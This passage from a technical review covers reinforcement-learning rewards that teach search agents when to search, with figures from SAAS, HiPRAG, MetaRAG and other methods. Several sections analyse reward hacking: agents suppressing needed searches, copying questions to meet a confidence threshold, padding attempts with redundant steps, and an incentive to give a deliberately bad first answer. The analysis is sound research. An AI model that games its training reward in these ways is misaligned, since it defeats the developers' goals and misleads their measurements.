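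The study also measures whether a new query draws on earlier results. If $N$ is the set of words in a query that weren't in the previous one, and $E$ is the set of words in all the documents returned so far, the measure is

$$\text{context-driven term adoption rate} = \frac{|N \cap E|}{|N|}$$

The average rate was 78 per cent for narrower queries and 21 per cent for repetitions. The study assigns a rate of zero to a query with no new words, so exact repeats lower the average for repetitions by definition. Agents can also use what they have read without copying its words. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that agents repeat themselves when they aren't using what they have read.

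The repetition rate in the logs is far above the 0 to 5 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. Part of the gap comes from how repetition is defined. Repetitions in the logs have an average word overlap of about 82 per cent, so many would fall below the stricter threshold of 0.85. The tasks and agents also differed.

The way the study reconstructs sessions may also make searches look more repetitive than they were. The logs don't record which agent sent a request or which attempt it belonged to, so the researchers grouped queries from the same internet address if they were similar in meaning and no more than ten minutes apart. The 14.44 million requests came from 558 addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so many addresses probably belonged to research groups running agents in bulk. During reinforcement learning, an agent makes several attempts at the same question at about the same time. If queries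 from separate attempts were grouped into one session, their opening queries would look like repeats by a single agent. The researchers removed extreme bursts of repetition, but smaller ones could remain.

The logs also don't record which models were used or whether their answers were right. The study therefore treats repetition as a possible sign of a stalled search, and notes that it could also result from verification or from limits in the software that controls the agent. Repetition is common in the traffic, but the 33.7 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much searching deep-research agents could avoid.

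### What developers report about deployed models

Companies that deploy agents have far more transcripts than academic researchers do, but their public guides give advice and anecdotes instead of rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) gives the most specific account of excess searching. It describes how the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adapted their prompt to GPT-5. The old prompt told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. Earlier models had needed this encouragement, but GPT-5 already gathered a lot of context by default. On small tasks, it kept searching when its internal knowledge would have been enough.

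Cursor's developers softened the instruction, and they report that GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search. The guide doesn't give search counts from before or after the change. GPT-5 was searching for context in a coding task, so the example may not carry over fully to web research. It does show that a prompt can cause some unnecessary searching in a finished model, and that a milder prompt can reduce it.

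To limit searching, the same guide suggests lowering the setting that controls how much the model reasons, which also affects how readily it uses tools. It also suggests telling the model to stop once about 70 per cent of the top results point to the same place. The strictest example allows at most two tool calls and tells the model to answer even if the answer might not be fully correct. Kotha and colleagues recommend giving the model this kind of permission because it makes stopping easier while the model is still uncertain.

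Two OpenAI guides report similar problems. *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that firm instructions to be thorough can lead to too many tool calls. *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* lists tool overuse and underthinking among the recurring issues OpenAI staff saw while working with hundreds of startups, but doesn't state how common either problem was.

Anthropic had similar trouble while developing its research system, in which a lead agent assigns parts of a task to others. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's account of early versions that started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic addressed this mainly by changing the prompts. These were prototypes, so the account doesn't show how often the released system did the same.

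Unnecessary searching was still a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* cautions that a higher reasoning setting can lead to it if the task has weak stopping criteria, conflicting instructions or open-ended access to tools. The guide recommends a retrieval budget that limits searches by the evidence still needed, not by a fixed number. For an ordinary question, the model should start with one broad search and answer if the results support the main points. It should search again only if it has a reason, such as a missing fact, a document it has to read or a request for exhaustive coverage, and not to improve the answer's phrasing or add examples.

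Such a rule avoids the main fault of a fixed cap because an agent can keep searching if it still lacks a necessary fact. But it depends on the model judging correctly whether it has enough evidence, and OpenAI doesn't publish a test of how well GPT-5.5 follows the rule.

The newer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, doesn't warn about excess searching. It warns instead that GPT-6.2 Astra may stop too early, propose a next step and wait for the user to confirm it. The lack of a warning about excess searching is at most weak evidence that the newer model searches less, because the guide doesn't report any search counts. Its suggested prompts tell the model to persist until it has completed and verified every part of the task. Cursor's experience with GPT-5 is a reason to check whether such instructions also cause unnecessary searches.

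## Can training remove needless searches and keep the needed ones?

Changing the reward can cut the number of searches roughly in half with a loss of about one right answer per hundred questions, at least for small agents on the usual question sets. These averages come from *SAAS*, whose 7B agent lost considerably more accuracy on some multi-hop questions. The simplest change, a fixed penalty for every search, works much worse.

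### A fixed charge for every search

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every search costs a fixed amount $c$. The reward for an attempt with $N$ searches is then

$$R = A - cN$$

where $A$ is 1 or 0 depending on the answer. *SAAS* tested a penalty of this kind before introducing its own method. The agent made far fewer searches, but its accuracy fell below that of an agent trained only on answers, and training collapsed around step 250. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the suppression of needed searches. It calls this reward hacking, because the agent avoided the penalty without learning when to search.

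The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty or results for other sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that every fixed penalty fails. A small penalty is sensible in principle, because an agent that maximizes this reward should search again whenever doing so raises its chance of a right answer by more than the penalty, $c$. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with 7B models, a search engine added 19 points on HotpotQA. In *AutoSearch*, Sun and colleagues counted 2.65 searches per HotpotQA question for a Search-R1 agent of that size. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the agent would lose 0.13 in penalties and gain 0.19 from more right answers, so searching would still raise its reward.

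But the agent has to discover this by trial and error, and GRPO can train it to do the opposite. Early in training, all the attempts at a hard question often fail, so an answer-only reward produces no update. With a fixed penalty per search, the rewards differ because the numbers of searches differ. If four failed attempts made zero, one, two and four searches, their advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, regardless of the size of the penalty. Training therefore discourages searching on the questions that the agent can't yet answer. This assumes that wrong answers are also penalized for searches, which SAAS doesn't specify for its fixed penalty.

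Exempting the first few searches would make the penalty milder, but no single number of exempt searches suits every question and model. Sun and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5 models to make a set number of searches. The 14B model came close to its best accuracy with one search on NQ, but needed three on Bamboogle. On Bamboogle, the 7B model did best with two, and the 3B model was still improving at the largest number they tried.

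### Rewarding only confident queries

The *Search Wisely* reward mentioned earlier has no explicit charge for searching and instead requires confident queries. Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in its queries, including the markers around them. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } \min(p_1, \dots, p_m) > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

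An attempt without any search needs only a correct answer to earn the reward. Wu and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ to 0.4. They started from a 3B Search-R1 agent because a model trained from scratch with this reward didn't learn to search effectively. They trained the agent for another 200 steps and compared it with one that had the same extra training on the ordinary reward.

| Reward during extra training | Exact match | Over-search | Under-search |
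|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.9% | 21.10% | 42.04% |
| Answer and confident queries | 34.4% | 19.89% | 34.71% |

Over-search barely changed, which makes sense because a confident search for a fact the agent already knows still earns the full reward. The threshold slightly discourages long attempts, since each query is another chance to fail. If each query had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, an attempt with four queries would pass only 66 per cent of the time. But the threshold discourages queries with unlikely wording, whether or not they are needed.

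An agent could also meet the threshold by copying the question, since copied words are easy to predict. In one published example consistent with this, the agents were asked which country the football club Sul America Esporte Clube is in. The new agent searched using almost exactly the question's wording and correctly answered Brazil, while the agent with the ordinary reward didn't search and gave no definite answer. A copied query works for a single fact, but it would be less useful for a multi-hop question whose second query depends on the first result.

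The exact threshold hardly mattered. Average exact match was 34.1 per cent with a threshold of 0.2 and 33.6 per cent with 0.6.

### Rewarding well-judged steps

HiPRAG evaluates each step during training. A search step counts as well judged if HiPRAG's memory test doesn't flag it, and a step without a search counts if a judge model finds no error in it. With $A$ and $F$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and a correct format, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

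$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4AF\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N_{\text{steps}}}$$

A correct, well-formatted attempt earns between 1 and 1.4, depending on its share of well-judged steps. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 no matter how few searches the agent made, so it can't earn the bonus by giving up early.

The bonus can still favour redundant searches. In the invented example about the birthplace of the Sydney Opera House's architect, HiPRAG's test flagged only the first of four searches, although the last two were redundant. The rewards for three correct attempts would be as follows.

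| What the agent does | Well-judged steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the architect, then the birthplace | 1 of 2 | 1.2 |
| Makes both searches, then the two redundant ones | 3 of 4 | 1.3 |
| Recalls the architect, then searches for the birthplace | 2 of 2 | 1.4 |

The best attempt earns the most, as it should. But an agent that has already made an unnecessary search can raise its reward by adding redundant searches or obvious facts from memory, because either increases the share of steps that pass. The 3B agents that Wu and colleagues trained with PPO still made about 29 per cent fewer searches than Search-R1. In SAAS's tests of 7B agents, however, HiPRAG searched more than Search-R1, so the effect on total searches isn't consistent.

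The clearest evidence about the balance between the two kinds of mistake comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained an instruction-tuned 3B Qwen2.5 model with PPO and gave the bonus for only one kind of step.

| Steps that earn the bonus | Correct answers | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Search steps only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Memory steps only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
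| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Rewarding restraint alone increased under-search compared with no bonus and didn't improve accuracy. Rewarding reliable memory steps alone raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and rewarding both raised it by 4.8. Compared with the memory bonus alone, the full reward lowered over-search by 1.7 points but more than doubled under-search. With the full reward, the agent therefore searches less but has less protection against wrong guesses.

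The over-search rates reported for the agent with a bonus only for search steps may be a copying error. They match the full-reward agent's rates to the first decimal place on all seven question sets, which is very unlikely for two separately trained agents. The under-search comparison doesn't have this problem.

In all six combinations of model and algorithm the paper tested, the full reward raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 points and lowered under-search by 2.1 to 18.9 points. With a bonus coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.4, accuracy in the 3B experiment was only 59.6 per cent, and with 0.6 it was 62.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large bonus encourages short, cautious attempts and discourages steps that might correct a mistake.

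Later tests give conflicting results on whether HiPRAG is more accurate than Search-R1. HiPRAG's own reward and tests accept any answer that contains the reference answer, so the agent isn't rewarded for being brief. Sun and colleagues required an exact match and found that an instruction-tuned 3B HiPRAG agent averaged 7.9 per cent, compared with 34.6 for Search-R1. They link HiPRAG's lower accuracy to its fewer searches. Long answers seem a more likely cause of such a large gap, because *SAAS* used a judge model and scored a 3B HiPRAG agent at 43.6 per cent and Search-R1 at 41.2.

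The checks took a fairly small share of training time, 42 seconds of a 325-second step, or about 13 per cent. Replacing the commercial judges with open-weight 4B models left the over-search rate unchanged but raised the under-search rate from 38.1 to 42.4 per cent. A weak judge probably misses more of the agent's factual errors, which makes answering from memory look safer than it is.

### Charging only for searches beyond what was needed

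*SAAS* uses the model's own attempts to decide which searches to charge for. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each question, four without a search engine and four with one. Let $n_0$ and $n_s$ be the numbers of correct attempts without and with the engine. For a correct attempt with $N$ searches, the adjustment to the reward is

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N & \text{if } n_0 \ge 2 \\ -0.05\,\max(0, N - N_{\min}) & \text{if } n_0 = 0 \text{ and } n_s > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

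Here $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt that had access to the engine. On a question the model can answer without searching, every search carries a penalty of 0.05. On a question that needs search, only searches beyond $N_{\min}$ are penalized. If exactly one attempt without the engine succeeds, it is unclear whether the question needs search, so no searches are penalized.

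The full reward is the F1 score of the answer, plus this adjustment if F1 is exactly 1. The table gives the reward for correct attempts of different lengths.

| Question | One search | Two searches | Four searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can answer it alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Needs search, shortest correct attempt used one | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Needs search, shortest correct attempt used two | – | 1.00 | 0.90 |
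| Ambiguous | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SAAS applies GRPO separately to the attempts with and without the search engine, so the penalty for searching is stronger when the agent answers more reliably. Suppose the model can answer a question without searching, and it also makes four attempts with the engine, three of which succeed after one, two and four searches. If the remaining attempt fails, the attempt with four searches still gets an advantage of +0.36, because correctness affects the reward far more than the number of searches does. If the remaining attempt instead succeeds after one search, the attempt with four searches gets −1.63. Heavy pressure to search less therefore begins only when the agent consistently answers the question correctly. The fixed penalty had no such safeguard if it also applied to wrong answers.

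One lucky guess can still set $N_{\min}$ too low for a question. If the guess involved no search, every search on that question lowers the reward by 0.05. There is also a small loophole, because the penalty applies only to answers with a perfect F1 score. Suppose the model can answer a question without searching, and the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". If the agent adds "USA", its F1 score is 0.8 and it receives no penalty. The exact answer after five searches, the maximum allowed, would receive a reward of only 0.75.

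SAAS first rewards the agent only for its answers, until its performance on validation questions stops improving, and then adds search penalties. Once the penalties begin, the 3B agent's searches fall quickly from about 2.0 to below 1.0 per question. Its F1 score dips slightly and then remains stable.

The order of the stages matters a great deal. The next table compares versions of the 3B agent.

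| Training | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
| Full SAAS method | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Charges from the beginning | 40.9% | 0.95 |
| Search boundary fixed before training | 42.8% | 1.07 |

Penalizing searches from the start of training saved only 18 searches per hundred questions compared with the full method, and it lost 4.9 right answers. The agent probably never learned to use the search engine well, so the missing searches don't fully explain the lower accuracy. The fixed-boundary version tested the original model once to decide which questions needed search. Its lower accuracy supports SAAS's argument that the penalties should adjust as the model changes.

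Some of these differences may be noise between training runs. With the full method, *SAAS* also varied how many of the four attempts without search had to succeed before a question counted as answerable alone. Accuracy was 43.1 per cent when one success was required, 45.8 with two, 43.7 with three and 43.0 with four. Accuracy fell beyond two and the number of searches barely changed, even though a stricter rule penalises searches on fewer questions and would be expected to increase searching without reducing accuracy. The paper attributes this to less stable estimates of which questions the model can answer alone, but it doesn't report repeated runs that would rule out chance.

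### How much accuracy does SAAS give up?

*SAAS* states in its abstract that its method maintains accuracy. The fairest comparison is with an agent trained from the same model using GRPO and rewarded only for its answers. Compared with that agent, the 7B model trained with SAAS made 67 per cent fewer searches per question (0.97, down from 2.94), but its average accuracy was also lower (48.7 per cent, down from 50.2).

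| Question set | Searches, answer only | Searches, SAAS | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, SAAS | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.26 | 0.56 | 73.9% | 74.0% | +0.1 |
| PopQA | 2.40 | 1.01 | 48.0% | 47.4% | −0.6 |
| NQ | 2.32 | 0.74 | 48.3% | 47.8% | −0.5 |
| HotpotQA | 3.02 | 0.96 | 57.6% | 53.6% | −4.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.86 | 1.18 | 49.2% | 45.9% | −3.3 |
| MuSiQue | 3.63 | 1.30 | 25.3% | 22.6% | −2.7 |
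| Bamboogle | 3.10 | 1.02 | 48.8% | 49.6% | +0.8 |

Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.3 points on the three single-hop sets, but by 2.3 points on the four multi-hop sets, despite a gain of one question out of 125 on Bamboogle. HotpotQA had the largest loss, although the agent trained on questions from that set. The agent averaged fewer than one search per HotpotQA question, and most of those questions require two facts.

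The other two models lost less accuracy on average. The 3B agent lost 0.7 points while its searches halved, and the Qwen3-4B agent lost 0.8 points with 43 per cent fewer searches. Accuracy fell in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, including HotpotQA for all three models. The results therefore fit a small loss of accuracy, concentrated on harder questions, better than they fit no loss.

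SAAS doesn't measure under-search directly, so it can't show how many of the lost answers came from guessing too early, but the memory test gives a partial answer. For every hundred questions, the 7B agent trained only on answers made about 42 searches for facts it could have given from memory, while the SAAS agent made about 5. These searches make up only 37 of the 197 that SAAS removed. The model couldn't have answered the other 160 or so from memory. Most of those were probably redundant or fruitless, since accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but some must have been useful.

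Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much a right answer is worth. On average, the 7B agent saved about 130 searches for each right answer it lost, or about 66 cents at the price of $5 per thousand searches that Xie and colleagues cite. On HotpotQA, it saved only about 50 searches, or 26 cents, per lost answer. Shorter waits and less text to process would add to the savings. The trade could be worthwhile for casual questions, but few people would accept it for medical or legal research.

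Many unnecessary searches also remained. The 7B agent still searched on 45.9 per cent of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with 52.5 per cent for the agent fine-tuned on its own correct attempts with no penalty for searching. SAAS was more accurate and made fewer searches overall, but much of its improvement over an agent that always searches may come from practice at answering without search.

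Half of the attempts during SAAS training have no search engine, and the agent learns from those attempts too. None of the SAAS ablations separates the effect of this practice from the effect of the search penalties. Training an agent on the same mixture of attempts without the penalties would show how much of the reduction in searches depends on them.

### Other things to charge for

SEM, the method that Sha and colleagues tested on arithmetic and exam questions, charges for searching after a correct first answer. The agent has to write a preliminary answer $a_1$ before it can search. If it then searches, it writes a second answer $a_2$. For a correctly formatted attempt, the reward is

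$$R = \begin{cases} F_1(a_1) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ is good enough and the agent stops} \\ F_1(a_2) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ is not good enough and the agent searches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that searches after a good first answer therefore loses the whole reward, a far larger penalty than 0.05. This also creates an incentive to give a bad first answer on purpose. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly from memory and a 90 per cent chance after searching. If it gives its best first answer and stops, its expected reward is 0.5. If it gives its best first answer and then searches, it gets a reward only when the first answer was wrong, so its expected reward is at most 0.45. If it deliberately gives a bad first answer and then searches, its expected reward is 0.9. The accuracy of the first answers would show whether agents learn to do this.

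SEM's 14B agent had the highest exact-match scores on HotpotQA (40.4 per cent) and MuSiQue (20.6 per cent). ReSearch, whose training was unstable, scored 33.3 and 14.4 per cent. On arithmetic, SEM's agent scored 79.4 per cent, below the baseline's 83.9 per cent.

Sun and colleagues describe OTC (Optimal Tool Calls) as comparing the number of tool calls in a whole attempt with an estimate of the best number. This resembles SAAS's use of the shortest correct attempt. StepSearch rewards finding new information that resembles the reference documents and subtracts a penalty for repeated documents. It therefore doesn't penalize a first search for a fact the agent already knows, and its format requires at least one search. This explains why, in SAAS's tests, the 7B StepSearch agent searched on almost every question it could answer without searching.

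AutoSearch penalizes searches made after an intermediate answer is first correct. If that happens after search $t_c$, each search up to that point adds about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$ to the reward, and each later one subtracts 0.1. When the first search is enough, the search reward totals 0.35 for an attempt with one search, 0.25 with two and 0.05 with four, in addition to the reward for the answer. If no intermediate answer is correct, each search adds 0.025, which encourages the agent to keep searching. Searches that improve the intermediate answer earn a further reward.

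Sun and colleagues tested the efficiency part of this reward by removing it from a 3B agent's training. Over six question sets, the agent averaged 3.28 searches per question and an exact match of 43.3 per cent without it, compared with 1.36 searches and 44.3 per cent with it. Accuracy on HotpotQA was also higher with it, at 39.4 per cent compared with 36.6, so a large reduction in searching doesn't have to harm multi-hop answers. However, the agent trained without the efficiency reward still earned credit for searches that improved its answer, so it may have searched more than an agent rewarded only for its answers.

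AutoSearch doesn't penalize the first search, and its agents rarely skip it. The 7B agent averaged 1.04 searches per question on TriviaQA, compared with 0.56 for the SAAS agent. AutoSearch therefore seems to teach the agent when to stop searching more than whether to search at all.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare the agent's actions with its own confidence. Before each decision, the agent considers a randomly proposed action, either searching or answering, and then chooses for itself. In a separate pass, the training program asks the same model whether it can confidently answer the question from what it has so far. The belief score is

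$$b = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$$

A decision is consistent if the agent answers when $b$ is positive or searches when it is negative. The reward is

$$R = A\,(1 + 0.1\,C)$$

where $C$ is the share of consistent decisions. This method needs no judge model, but the belief can be wrong. An agent that wrongly thinks it lacks an answer earns the bonus for searching, provided that its final answer is correct.

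The ablations on a 3B model show the same trade-off as HiPRAG's.

| Reward for consistency | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Search decisions only | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Answer decisions only | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Both | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| Both, including attempts with wrong answers | 39.6% | 1.12 |

Checking only search decisions for consistency made the agent search less and slightly reduced its accuracy. Checking only the decision to answer made it search more and slightly raised its accuracy. With both checks, the agent made a quarter fewer searches than without the consistency reward and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. The largest loss came from rewarding consistency in attempts with wrong answers. This supports the approach of HiPRAG, SAAS and MetaRAG, which adjust the search reward only when the answer is correct.

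The improvement doesn't require the model's uncertainty to become a much better guide to what it can answer. Qi and colleagues tested how well a 7B model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 59.5 before MetaRAG training and 60.2 afterwards, which is still poor. Search-R1 and HiPRAG agents scored below the untrained model.

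### From four searches to dozens

Qi and colleagues also tested their 7B agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions on which finished deep-research agents make dozens of searches. The 7B agents had been trained only on NQ and HotpotQA, and they searched with BM25.

| Agent | Searches per question | Correct answers | Relevant evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRAG | 3.14 | 3.49% | 3.73% |
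| GiGPO | 2.32 | 2.65% | 3.10% |
| HiPRAG | 2.62 | 1.69% | 2.71% |
| Search-R1 | 2.38 | 1.45% | 2.78% |

MetaRAG searched the most and did best, which suggests that its training hadn't simply taught it to search less. But if the test used all 830 questions, MetaRAG answered only 29 correctly, compared with 22 for GiGPO. All four agents stopped after about three searches, having found almost none of the evidence. Their main problem was clearly searching too little, so we can learn little from this test about whether such rewards would remove needless searches from long research runs.

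Some of the rewards would also need changes to work at that length. SAAS subtracts 0.05 for each extra search and allows at most five searches, so its penalty never exceeds 0.25. If the shortest correct attempt at a research question took 14 searches and another correct attempt took 35, the second would lose 1.05 for its 21 extra searches. Its reward would be −0.05, lower than that of a completely wrong answer. HiPRAG's bonus avoids this because a correct, well-formatted answer always receives at least 1. But in a run of 30 steps, one unnecessary search would lower the reward by only about 0.013.

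The number of needed searches is also harder to estimate when right answers are rare. Suppose an agent answers a hard question correctly in a quarter of its attempts. Among groups of four attempts with at least one right answer, 62 per cent contain exactly one. That attempt alone sets SAAS's minimum, so if the question needs search, SAAS does not penalise any of the attempt's searches, even redundant ones. More attempts per question would improve the estimate, but each could involve dozens of searches.
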